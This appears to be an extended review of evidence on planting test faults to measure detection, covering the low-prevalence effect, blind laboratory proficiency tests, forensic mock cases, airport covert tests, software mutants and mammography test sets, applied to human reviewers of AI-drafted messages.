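People could miss faults more often when faults are rare because they demand more evidence before reporting one, because they become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones, or because they stop looking too soon. The evidence is strongest for the first explanation, a change in criterion. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of performance at a prevalence of 40% to 60% with performance at 1% to 30%. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones, differed by 0.1 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero.

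The estimate of the criterion shift is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals are more likely to publish striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had to exclude more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications did not report enough data.

Sensitivity may still fall in some settings. In the mammography study, d′ works out to about 1.8 in the test session and 1.4 in the clinic. Readers in the test session caught 88% of the cancers and flagged 27% of the healthy cases. If only their criterion had changed from the clinic, catching that many cancers would have meant flagging about 42% of the healthy cases. Chen and Howe also report that bursts of frequent targets raised the sensitivity of the newly trained airport screeners and of specialists screening for cervical cancer. These exceptions to the overall pattern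 are small, but they involve people trained for the job.

Stopping early is harder to separate from a changed criterion. Someone who examines fewer objects has fewer chances to find a weapon or to mistake a hairdryer for one, so hits and false alarms both fall. Researchers therefore look at behaviour during the search. In the 2005 experiment, people declared a picture empty much faster when tools were rare. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. A reviewer can also stop early in a long document, so a planted error on the last page, unlike one in the opening paragraph, would also test whether the reviewer kept reading.

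Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that some misses come from accidentally pressing the wrong key. They had 20 people search for tools and let half of them correct their previous answer with a key press.

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
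| 2% | 31% | 10% |

For people without the correction key, sensitivity (d′) was about 3.7 at both 50% and 2% prevalence, while the criterion (c) rose from about 0.6 to 1.4 as prevalence fell. This looks like a pure change of criterion, but people with the key corrected many of their misses a moment later, so they had often seen the tool and pressed "absent" out of habit. Their average response took less than three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff acknowledge that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so such slips probably explain little in the clinic. Chen and Howe add that a correction option did not remove the prevalence effect in harder searches.

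In a laboratory study, Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately radiologists and other readers detected disease. This result is evidence against a loss of sensitivity, but it is compatible with the low-prevalence effect, in which readers miss a larger share of cases when disease is rare. As Evans and colleagues explain, the study measured accuracy by the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold. A reader who only moves the threshold stays on the same curve, so the area doesn't change even if the detection rate falls. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as expected if the readers had shifted their thresholds.

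### How planted faults affect the detection of real ones

If reviewers can't tell planted faults from real ones, they respond to the total share of faulty items, so planting faults helps them catch more of both kinds. If they can tell, real faults seem as rare to them as before, and detection improves only for planted faults.

Chen and Howe tested something close to the case in which people can't tell injected items from real ones. They compared two ways of searching images for simulated tumours, which were present in 4% of the images. In one condition, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements, as at a breast-screening service in the Australian state of Victoria. In the other, one person searched each image, and Chen and Howe used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. The participants knew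 about the extra images and received feedback only on those, but the added targets looked the same as the others.

Chen and Howe then scored only the original images. In a first experiment, with letters as targets, they estimated odds of about 9 to 1 that the detection rate was higher with the added images, and 6 to 1 that the false alarm rate was higher. A second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. The detection rate again probably rose, but the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to recommend a clinical trial but decided against it.

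The participants were mostly students, and the two conditions also differed in how many people searched each image. Still, the experiment supports the idea that people who know some items are tests can become readier to flag the rest. The gain in detection came from a lower criterion, so an organisation that plants faults to improve real detection should also expect more false alarms.

We can use the ideal criterion to calculate how the frequency of faults affects a score. Suppose a team receives 1,000 AI-drafted messages, 20 of which have a real fault, and an evaluator adds messages with planted faults that look like the real ones. The reviewers have d′ = 2 and treat misses and false alarms as equally bad.

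| Planted faults added | Total prevalence | Detection rate, real and planted | False alarms among the 980 sound messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 17% | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 20% | 2 |
| 20 | 3.9% | 27% | 5 |
| 50 | 6.7% | 37% | 10 |

With 50 planted faults, reviewers catch 37% of both the planted and the real faults while the programme runs. If the team then stops planting faults, reviewers catch 17% of the real ones, so the earlier score overstates later detection by 20 percentage points. Actual reviewers' detection rates would probably change less, so these figures show the direction of the change better than its size. If reviewers recognised every planted fault as a test, they would score 100% on the tests but still catch only 17% of the real faults.

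Airports that project threats all year round are better off. At the rate Hofer and Schwaninger examined, one projection per 50 bags, a screener sees a threat in about 2% of bags, and nearly all of these threats are projected. Without projections, the share would be close to zero. As long as the programme continues and the images are convincing, the higher prevalence should help screeners find real weapons, and it doesn't make the score wrong.

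The benefit may not extend to every kind of fault. Chen and Howe describe a test from the 2007 experiments in which frequent decoys helped people find rare targets of the same category. A common tool helped people find a rare one, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun in 1%. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, looked at millions of searches by people playing a game with 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see, but the gap is large. An evaluator who plants only wrong refund amounts could make reviewers better at catching those while they still miss invented policies.

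### Limits of matching the natural rate

Planting faults at the same rate as real ones nearly doubles the total prevalence, because the real faults are still in the queue. Adding 20 planted faults to a queue of 1,000 items that already has 20 real ones raises the prevalence from 2% to 3.9%. An evaluator therefore can't match the natural rate by adding faulty items alone.

An evaluator could keep the prevalence at 2% by adding 49 sound messages with each planted fault, but 20 planted faults would then double the team's workload. Replacing some ordinary messages would avoid the extra work only if someone else reviewed the messages the team no longer saw. An evaluator can also plant very few faults and collect results for longer, though a small test gives an imprecise score.

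Evans and colleagues added their 50 cancers slowly, but this still raised the prevalence in the clinic from about 0.3% to 1%. They considered the change too small to matter, and a rough calculation supports them. If the radiologists' criterion moved with the logarithm of the odds at the same rate as it did between 1% and 50%, tripling the prevalence would have raised the detection rate by about 4 points. This bias is small compared with the 18-point gap between the clinic and the test session, but it suggests that 70% slightly overstates the share of such cancers the practice would catch without planted cases.

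The evaluator also needs to know the natural rate, which changes over time. If an AI system improves until only 5 of its 1,000 messages have a fault, a programme that still adds 50 planted faults will differ more from ordinary work. In the ideal model, the gap between detection with and without the tests grows from 20 points to 28. This is an extrapolation from image search, since direct evidence on prevalence in AI-assisted review is scarce. Caruso and colleagues name cues from AI systems among the factors that can alter the low-prevalence effect, but did not include them in their analysis.

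### Feedback after each test item

The immediate feedback that threat image projection gives screeners can change how readily they flag, and the direction depends on which items receive it.

In most experiments with feedback, people receive it on every item. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 trials, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 10%. With feedback, people became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, as in the usual low-prevalence effect, but the same people became more willing to do so without feedback. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either condition.

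Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "no" and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and answer "yes" less often. Caruso and colleagues likewise found a larger shift in criterion with feedback after every trial than without feedback. They conclude that laboratory studies may overstate the effect in jobs where people rarely learn whether they were right. The radiologists in the clinic received no such feedback and still missed 30% of the cancers, so the effect probably doesn't disappear in those jobs.

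A programme of planted faults can give feedback only on the planted items, because those are the only ones for which the evaluator knows the answer. Since all of them are faulty, reviewers learn about their hits and misses but never about their false alarms, which should push them towards flagging more. In both the 2012 study and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), false feedback that exaggerated people's misses had that effect. The bursts in the 2007 experiments and the added images in Chen and Howe's also came with feedback and lowered the criterion, but they raised the prevalence too, so they can't show how much the feedback contributed.

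An evaluator who mainly wants to measure performance could withhold the results until the test is over. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given at the end of a block of trials, although all their data on this came from a single publication. If the aim is to make reviewers more alert, immediate feedback may help, but the programme has to continue, because Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. If message reviewers respond in the same way, a detection rate from a month of testing would be out of date within a day of the last planted error.

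## What changes when reviewers know they are being tested

The radiologists who read planted mammograms in a test session knew it was a study, so awareness may explain part of the 18-point gap between the session and the clinic. An evaluator can isolate the effect of awareness by giving people the same items twice, once in an open test, where they know which items are tests, and once in a blind test, where the items look like ordinary work. The best such comparisons come from medical laboratories, which made more errors when the tests were blind. It is less certain how much of the difference comes from awareness, because disguising a sample can also change other things about the test.

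### The same samples, declared and disguised

Laboratories regularly take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them samples with known contents and scores their answers. Most of these tests are open, meaning that the laboratory can see that the samples are tests and usually knows when they will arrive.

In the 1970s the US Center for Disease Control ran an open testing programme for laboratories that checked urine for drugs. LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977) added a blind test of the same laboratories, reported in *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*. They gave urine samples containing drugs to hospital administrators and officials at methadone centres, who forwarded them to their usual laboratories as if they came from patients. The laboratories also received identical samples by post as part of the open programme,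 so easier samples in the open test can't explain any difference in errors.

According to a summary in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), the laboratories missed drugs more often in the blind samples than in the open test, and also more often reported drugs that were not there. That they made fewer errors of both kinds in the open test suggests that awareness made them better at telling what was in the sample. If it had only made them readier to report a drug, they would have had fewer misses but more false alarms. Prevalence, by contrast, mostly changes how readily people flag.

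A later pilot study, *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988), tested 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. The researchers added commonly abused drugs to some samples of drug-free urine, at concentrations typical of casual use, and left others clean. The laboratories had more "apparent false-negatives" in the blind test than in the open one. However, Davis and colleagues warn that they had significant difficulty carrying out the blind test and comparing its results with the open test's.

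An apparent false negative can result from a customer's reporting threshold rather than a laboratory mistake. If a contract requires the laboratory to report a drug only above a certain concentration, and the blind sample contains less than that, the laboratory would correctly report a negative, but the evaluator would count a miss. In an open test with a lower threshold, the same laboratory would report the drug.

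The most detailed figures come from tests for lead in blood. For *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001), researchers disguised samples from up to 72 pools of blood as routine patient specimens and sent them to up to 42 certified clinical laboratories. The laboratories also received samples from the same pools in an open test. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was larger. For a target of 20, any result from 16 to 24 was acceptable.

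The laboratories' results were acceptable for 95.5% of the open samples and 82.3% of the blind ones. If the blind samples were representative of real specimens, the open test inflated the pass rate by about 13 percentage points.

The gap varied a lot between laboratories. In the first phase, 13 of 22 did significantly worse on the blind samples, although the difference might not have been enough for six of them to fail under US rules. Seven laboratories passed the open test but fell below the 80% pass mark on the blind samples, and two of these had such large discrepancies that the researchers investigated further.

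Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on open samples, but that most of the differences are clinically insignificant. This may be right for patients, since a slightly inaccurate reading often leads to the same treatment, but it is less reassuring for a regulator, because the open test passed about a third of the laboratories in the first phase that would have failed a blind one.

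Some of the gap could also come from repackaging the blind samples to look like patients' samples, which gives them an extra chance to pick up stray lead or deteriorate. Because an instrument measures the lead, the study is mainly about how carefully people follow a procedure. It is good evidence that awareness of being tested can change the quality of work, but the 13-point gap can't be applied to people who look for rare faults in bags or messages.

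### How extra care raises a score

Laboratories can do better on a test they know about without better staff or equipment. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes an "averaging problem", in which a laboratory analyses a test sample several times and reports the average, but would analyse an ordinary sample only once. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments for a test.

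Averaging can have a large effect. If the random error of one reading has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of

σ / √n

If the errors on the blind blood-lead samples were normally distributed around the target, with limits equally far from it on each side, the limits would have to be 1.35 standard deviations from the target for 17.7% of single readings to be unacceptable. Averaging readings reduces the standard deviation, so the averages would exceed the same limits less often.

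| Readings averaged | Distance to the limits, in standard deviations | Unacceptable results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 17.7% |
| 2 | 1.91 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 2.34 | 1.9% |

The laboratories' actual figure for open samples, 4.5%, is between the model's results for two and three readings. A modest amount of extra work could therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the study. This doesn't show that the laboratories averaged their readings, and the model is too simple for laboratories with gross discrepancies.

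People who review AI-drafted messages could similarly read a known test item twice. If a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching an error on each reading, and the two readings are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because someone who overlooks an invented returns policy once is likely to overlook it again.

### Mock cases in a forensic laboratory

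Forensic laboratories have a strong reason to know how accurate their ordinary work is, because it may help decide whether someone goes to prison. Yet most rely entirely on open tests, as Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020) report in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*. Those that have adopted blind tests are mainly federal.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a local government body that mostly serves the city's police, is an exception. It began sending mock cases to its own analysts in 2015, first in toxicology and later in drugs, firearms, fingerprints, DNA, and digital and video evidence. By 2018 it aimed to add mock cases equal to 5% of each section's casework, which meant 30 a month for drugs and one for firearms.

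A mock drink-driving case starts in the centre's Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections. Its staff generate a case number in the police records system and invent a driver with a name, a date of birth, a licence number and a Houston address. They buy tubes of blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's labels and seal the tubes in the kit that police officers use. They then take the kit to the police property room, where it gets a barcode and goes to the laboratory with the real evidence.

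For most other evidence, analysts can see who requested the analysis. The Quality Division therefore files requests in the names of police officers who have agreed to this. It tells the officer after filing the request, so that the officer knows about the case if an analyst calls with a question.

Mock fingerprint cases take more work to disguise, because state and federal databases contain the prints of everyone who works at the centre. Staff volunteers had their prints added to the local database under false names. The mock cases involve only property and other non-violent crimes, because the centre's examiners search prints from those crimes only in the local database. A search of the state or federal databases would show that the prints belonged to a colleague.

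From September 2015 to the end of 2018, analysts completed 901 mock cases and recognised 51 of them as tests. The table leaves out 40 firearms cases in which examiners knew they were taking part in a special check.

| Type of work | Mock cases completed | Recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
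| Fingerprint development | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA, digital and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 861 | 51 | 6% |

Hundl and colleagues report that the analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, but some sections define "satisfactory" generously. An analyst who finds no fingerprints on an object passes if they used the right techniques in the right order, because the evaluator can't be sure that a volunteer left usable prints.

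The perfect score also leaves out mistakes. In one drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box on the submission form that asked for fingerprint work on the packaging. The drug analysis went ahead without the fingerprint request, so the centre added a third check. In another case, an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone, and the centre rewrote its instructions. The blind programme found the first weakness, which an open test of drug identification would probably have missed because it would be unlikely to include a box on a police form.

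Sometimes the evaluator was wrong. One analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The Quality Division had contaminated the sample while preparing it, so the analyst's report was correct.

### Inconclusive answers in firearms cases

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. They can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 mock cases that Houston's examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners made 570 determinations in these cases, and none were unsatisfactory.

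Twenty-nine of the 570 involved items that were unsuitable for comparison, and the examiners said so each time. For another 12, the laboratory could not establish which gun had fired the items. The remaining 529 were comparisons with a known answer.

| Correct answer | Comparisons | Examiners gave the correct answer | Inconclusive | Examiners gave the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
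| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

The examiners' accuracy depends on how one counts inconclusive results. They gave a definite answer in only 304 of the 529 comparisons (57%), and all 304 answers were right. Neuman and colleagues don't count an inconclusive result as an error. They compare it to the detection limit of a chemical test, below which an analyst can't tell what is there. If a bullet is badly damaged, "inconclusive" may be the best answer, even though the person who fired the gun knows which gun it came from.

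An inconclusive answer may be justified, but an examiner could also give one to avoid a difficult judgement. To tell the two apart, the evaluator must decide beforehand which items have enough marks for a definite answer. The laboratory did not record this consistently, so we can't tell from the results how many of the 225 inconclusive answers were justified. The cases were also deliberately hard. Some involved Glock pistols, which leave poor marks on bullets, and Neuman and colleagues caution that the share of inconclusive results may not represent ordinary casework.

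Knowing they are being tested could also change how often examiners answer "inconclusive". The expected answer in an open firearms test is usually an identification or an elimination, and an examiner who knows this has a reason to choose one of them even when the marks are unclear. In ordinary casework, examiners can't assume that the evidence supports either conclusion. Houston did not give examiners the same items in an open test, so we can't tell from its results how large this effect is.

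### Covert tests at airports

The TSA's covert tests of airport screeners are also meant to be blind. In one programme, role players whom the screeners aren't supposed to recognise try to carry knives, guns and simulated explosives through checkpoints or put them in checked baggage.

Even these tests can overstate performance. GAO reports in its 2016 audit that the TSA runs two programmes of covert tests of how well screeners detect prohibited items. In 2015, the TSA decided that earlier results from one of them were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably higher than screeners' actual performance. An independent contractor had run its own tests and found a discrepancy. The TSA was still looking for the cause when GAO testified to Congress in June 2016.

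One possible explanation is that screeners recognized the TSA's role players, who work locally. A screener who has seen one before could search that person more thoroughly or alert colleagues. But the contractor might also have used objects that were harder to detect or scored the tests more strictly. Without knowing the cause or the pass rates, which the government keeps secret, we can conclude from this case only that calling a test covert doesn't guarantee a realistic score.

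A much better-known set of covert tests took place in 2015, when Department of Homeland Security auditors with no special knowledge or training tried to get through checkpoints at eight airports. News reports widely gave a failure rate of 95%, but the department classified the results, so outsiders can't check this figure. In *TSA*, a statement to Congress, Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport.

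This failure rate implies a detection rate more than 80 points below the 88% average hit rate on projected threats at one European airport. That gap does not show how much TIP inflates scores, because the two tests measure different things. TIP measures whether a screener notices a threat that is already in an X-ray image. Roth explains that the auditors tested the checkpoint as a whole, and that the failures came from technology and procedures as well as human error.

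The two results can differ widely even when both are accurate. Suppose testers take 100 weapons through a checkpoint, 50 in bags and 50 under their clothes.

- X-ray screeners flag 88% of the weapons in bags, which is 44. Colleagues then search those bags by hand and find 90% of the weapons, or about 40.
- A body scanner and pat-downs find 20% of the weapons under clothes, which is 10.

The checkpoint stops about 50 of the 100 weapons, even though the X-ray screeners' performance exactly matches their TIP scores. If the testers hid every weapon under their clothes, the checkpoint would stop only 20, and the X-ray screeners would have no chance to catch any.

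TIP also never tests the hand search, because the bag contains no weapon to find. To measure the inflation of TIP scores, an evaluator would need to put real test objects in bags and record whether the X-ray screener flagged each one, separately from what happened afterwards.

### How people recognise tests

People who do the same work every day notice small departures from it. Airport screeners can recognise a test when a projected threat appears at an odd angle, but the Houston analysts often recognised tests without finding any flaw in the evidence itself. Some toxicology analysts identified mock cases because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. Others noticed when several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived at the same time. A fingerprint examiner checked the record of who had handled an item and found the Quality Division on the list.

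The evidence itself could also make examiners suspect a test. One analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody using it would put their hands. Firearms examiners noticed bullets that looked too clean. In the drugs section, samples bought from a vendor didn't resemble the drugs sold on the streets of Houston.

Reusing items makes tests easier to recognise. One firearms examiner realised that a gun came from the laboratory's own reference collection. In the drugs section, two analysts who worked near each other happened to receive portions of the same sample at the same time. They noticed that their chemical readings were almost identical and worked out that both cases were tests.

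Crowdsourcing has the same problem on a larger scale. Companies that pay people online to label images or text often mix in check questions with known answers to see who is paying attention. Writing new questions costs money, so a company may reuse old ones. Workers who have seen a question before can answer it from memory and warn others about it. Their scores on the check questions are then a poor measure of how carefully they label everything else.

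A warning can spoil even well-disguised tests. If one screener recognises a role player and tells the rest of the checkpoint, later tests that morning are no longer blind. Predictable timing can also alert reviewers, even when nobody recognises a test item. If a manager always plants errors in the first week of the month, reviewers can work more carefully that week and relax afterwards.

How much recognition inflates a score depends on how often it happens and how much it helps:

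inflation from recognition = share of tests recognised × (detection rate when recognised − detection rate when not)

Suppose message reviewers catch every planted error they recognise as a test and 60% of the others. If they recognise 6% of the tests, as in Houston overall, the score is too high by 0.06 × 40, or 2.4 percentage points. If they recognise 11%, as in the drugs section, it is too high by 4.4 points, and if they recognise half, by 20 points. An evaluator who knows that reviewers recognised only a few of the tests can therefore expect the score to be only a few points too high.

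People can recognise a test and keep quiet, so the evaluator may not know that they spotted it. Houston gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for each mock case they correctly identify and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts also have to explain what gave the case away, which helps the Quality Division improve its disguises. This scheme probably makes the count of 51 more complete.

However, a correct guess doesn't prove that the disguise failed. One examiner who test-fired a gun thought it "smelled familiar" and concluded that the case was a test. She was right, but she had never examined that gun before. To interpret the 51 correct guesses, we would also need to know how many real cases analysts mistook for tests. If analysts suspect every unusual case, they will identify some mock cases by chance, and they may also give some real cases the extra care they give to tests.

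According to Hundl and colleagues, the gift cards had the side effect of making analysts "hyperaware" of the programme. Analysts who know that any case could be a test may work more carefully on all of them, which would improve the real work as well as the score. Parsons and colleagues suggest that occasional blind tests could discourage laboratories from giving open test samples special treatment. This would help patients only if laboratories took more care with patients' samples, rather than less care with the tests.

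## Whether planted faults are easier or harder than real ones

A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than the faults in reviewers' ordinary work. If so, the measured detection rate will be wrong even if reviewers never recognise the fault as a test. The most direct comparisons come from software engineering, where researchers measured how well automated tests, rather than people, find planted and real faults. Some of the planted faults were harder to find than real ones, so a detection rate based on planted faults can be too low as well as too high.

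### The mix of obvious and subtle faults

Suppose the message reviewers catch 95% of obvious errors, such as a refund larger than the customer's order, and 50% of subtle ones, such as a returns deadline that applies to a different product. The evaluator finds obvious errors easier to invent, so 80% of the planted errors are obvious. Only 20% of the AI system's own errors are.

| | Obvious | Subtle | Detection rate |
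|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% |
| Real errors | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59% |

The score is inflated by 27 percentage points, although the reviewers treat planted and real errors in exactly the same way. With two grades of difficulty, the inflation is

(share of obvious faults in the test − share in real work) × (detection rate for obvious faults − detection rate for subtle ones)

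which here is 0.6 × 45 = 27 points. If the evaluator had planted mostly subtle errors and the AI system had made mostly obvious ones, the score would have been 59% and the true rate 86%. By changing the mix, the evaluator can produce any score from 50% to 95% with the same reviewers. Airport screening has a similar problem when software projects many threats into simple bags.

The formula assumes that a planted subtle error is as hard to find as a real subtle error. That may not be true, since "subtle" is only the evaluator's label.

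### Seeded faults in software

To measure how well a suite of tests checks a program, researchers put faults into the program and count how many the tests detect. They can write the faults by hand or use a tool that makes mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a minus sign changed to a plus.

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared both kinds of planted fault with real ones. The largest program, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults that developers had corrected during testing and use. The other seven programs were much smaller and had 132 faults that ten people had written by hand, trying to make them realistic. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random suites of 100 test cases and calculated the average share of faults that a suite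 detected.

| Program | Mutants detected | Other faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 75% | 77% (real faults) |
| Seven small programs | 90% to 99% | 63% to 93% (hand-written faults) |

In Space, mutants gave nearly the same detection rate as real faults. In the small programs, the rate for hand-written faults was on average 22 points below the rate for mutants.

No program had both real and hand-written faults, so Andrews and colleagues had to compare the two kinds indirectly. On average, a single test case had a 14% chance of detecting a real fault in Space, but a 3.5% chance of detecting a hand-written fault in the small programs. Better test cases probably don't explain the difference, because the test cases for Space were less likely to detect mutants than those for most of the small programs. The researchers conclude that the hand-written faults were harder to find than real ones,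 so a score based on hand-written faults would be too low.

The difficulty probably came from how the original researchers selected the faults. They discarded the 38% of their initial set that at least 350 test cases detected, and another 18% that were too hard to detect. Removing easy faults makes sense when comparing two test suites, since a fault that both always find doesn't help determine which is better. But the remaining faults no longer indicate what share of real faults either suite would find. An evaluator who drops every planted message error that all the reviewers caught in a trial would lower the score in the same way.

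A repeat experiment casts some doubt on the close match between mutants and real faults in Space. Namin and Kakarla used a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the share of mutants a suite detected and the share of real faults it detected. Both results could be right, because the average detection rates can be equal even if the suites that detect the most mutants aren't the ones that detect the most real faults.

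In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed the fault. They counted the fault as "coupled" to mutants if the added test also detected a mutant that the other tests had missed. By this measure, 73% of the real faults were coupled to mutants.

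The other 27%, or 95 faults, had no such mutant. The researchers inspected each one and judged that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of them, but they saw no practical way to imitate the remaining 63. In 37 of those, the algorithm was wrong, and the developers had to modify or replace it. Others were very specific. For example, one program's table for converting accented letters into web page codes gave Ë the code for Ê, which a test exposes only if it looks up one of those letters. A test suite could detect every mutant and still miss faults like these.

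Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically and found that those with higher mutation scores were generally better at detecting real faults. This remained true when they controlled for how much of the program each suite ran, though they did not control for the number of tests in a suite. The finding supports using mutants to decide which of two suites is better, but it doesn't show that a suite that detects 80% of mutants will detect 80% of real faults. The researchers did not interpret the absolute scores.

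A manager could similarly use planted errors to compare two message reviewers without knowing how many real errors either misses. Even this comparison could be misleading if the reviewers have different strengths. Changing one digit in a refund amount is much like making a mutant, and a reviewer who checks every figure would do well on such errors. Another reviewer might be better at noticing when a whole reply follows the wrong policy, an error that resembles a wrong algorithm.

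We can't predict from the software results which planted errors people will find hard to detect. A test suite runs the program, so it can easily detect a one-character change that alters the output, but a person reading the same program might easily overlook that change.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

In breast screening, evaluators can use real cancers instead of inventing faults. Only about seven in 1,000 screened women have cancer, so measuring a reader's detection rate from ordinary work can take years. Several screening programmes therefore also use test sets of old mammograms with known diagnoses. The evaluator still chooses which cancers to include and what other information to provide. Some test sets deliberately include difficult cases, which would tend to make the score too low.

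Studies disagree about how well these tests predict clinical work. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study by Rutter and Taplin (2000) in which 27 US radiologists read a test set of 113 examinations, 30 of them with cancer. The radiologists' results correlated moderately with their performance in practice. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) report in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists' detection rate was higher in the clinic than on the test set.

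Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, made a closer comparison by having nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their performance in the clinic varied less from one radiologist to another. In the study by Evans and colleagues, by contrast, radiologists caught more cancers in the test session.

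Soh and colleagues suggest that readers did worse on the tests in the two earlier studies because they had more information in the clinic. The readers in Rutter and Taplin's study had ultrasound and magnified images only in the clinic, and those in the laboratory-effect study had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic. The same cancer can therefore be harder to find in a test. Message reviewers would also lack information if an evaluator planted a wrong refund for an invented customer with no order history. They could not look up the correct amount, and they might realize from the missing record that the message was a test.

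Soh and colleagues tried to give readers the same information in a test as in the clinic. They assembled about 200 examinations for each of ten experienced readers at an Australian screening service, all of which that reader had reported in the previous five years. The readers then read their own sets again under test conditions, either at their usual workplace or in a laboratory that resembled it. Some also had the women's earlier mammograms, as they would in the clinic.

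The researchers used Kendall's W, on which 1 means perfect agreement, to measure agreement between a reader's clinical and test decisions. As a baseline, five other readers read one of the sets twice under identical test conditions.

| Comparison | Agreement (W) |
|---|---|
| Clinic and test at the usual workplace, with earlier images | 0.72 |
| Clinic and laboratory, with earlier images | 0.73 |
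| Clinic and laboratory, without earlier images | 0.69 |
| Two identical test sessions | 0.77 |

When readers had earlier images, their test decisions agreed with their clinical decisions almost as well as the other group's agreed with its own previous test. But W, the measure of agreement, depends on how readers rank cases by suspicion. It can be high even if they send more women for further examination in the test than in the clinic, so a high W doesn't show that the detection rates match.

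The median detection rate was higher in the tests than in the clinic. The difference was not statistically significant, but Soh and colleagues warn that test conditions may inflate the rate. They considered whether readers had been more cautious about recalling women in the clinic, where national standards limit recalls. They doubted this because recalling more women in the test should also have produced more false alarms, and false alarms barely changed.

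The choice of cases may explain the increase better. The researchers designed each set to include ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the reader had missed but a colleague had found, although five sets had fewer than ten misses. In a set with ten of each, the reader's clinical detection rate was therefore 50%. Some of the misses would have been momentary lapses, so the reader could catch those cancers on another day without any change in skill or conditions. The baseline group read a set of this kind, and its median detection rate was 70% in both sessions. The comparison is rough because these were different readers, but it suggests that choosing so many missed cancers made the clinical rate artificially low.

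An evaluator who builds a test from past mistakes can run into the same problem. If message reviewers missed 30 errors last month and catch 15 of them in a test, they haven't necessarily improved, because some of the original misses may have been bad luck.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

Two benchmarks of AI systems that review scientific papers show how much a score depends on which errors the evaluator plants. Their detection rates don't apply to human reviewers.

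Litvak's first planted errors were too basic, and the AI systems caught nearly all of them. After several more attempts, Litvak had 100 errors, of which the best system caught 71. The benchmark's difficulty therefore reflects what AI systems could already catch, not how hard errors in published papers usually are to catch, and Litvak could just as easily have produced a higher or lower score.

To make the test harder, Litvak deleted text as well as changing it. One paper lost the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main outcome. Another lost its statements about preregistration (publishing a study plan in advance) and about whether the authors had reported everything they measured. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

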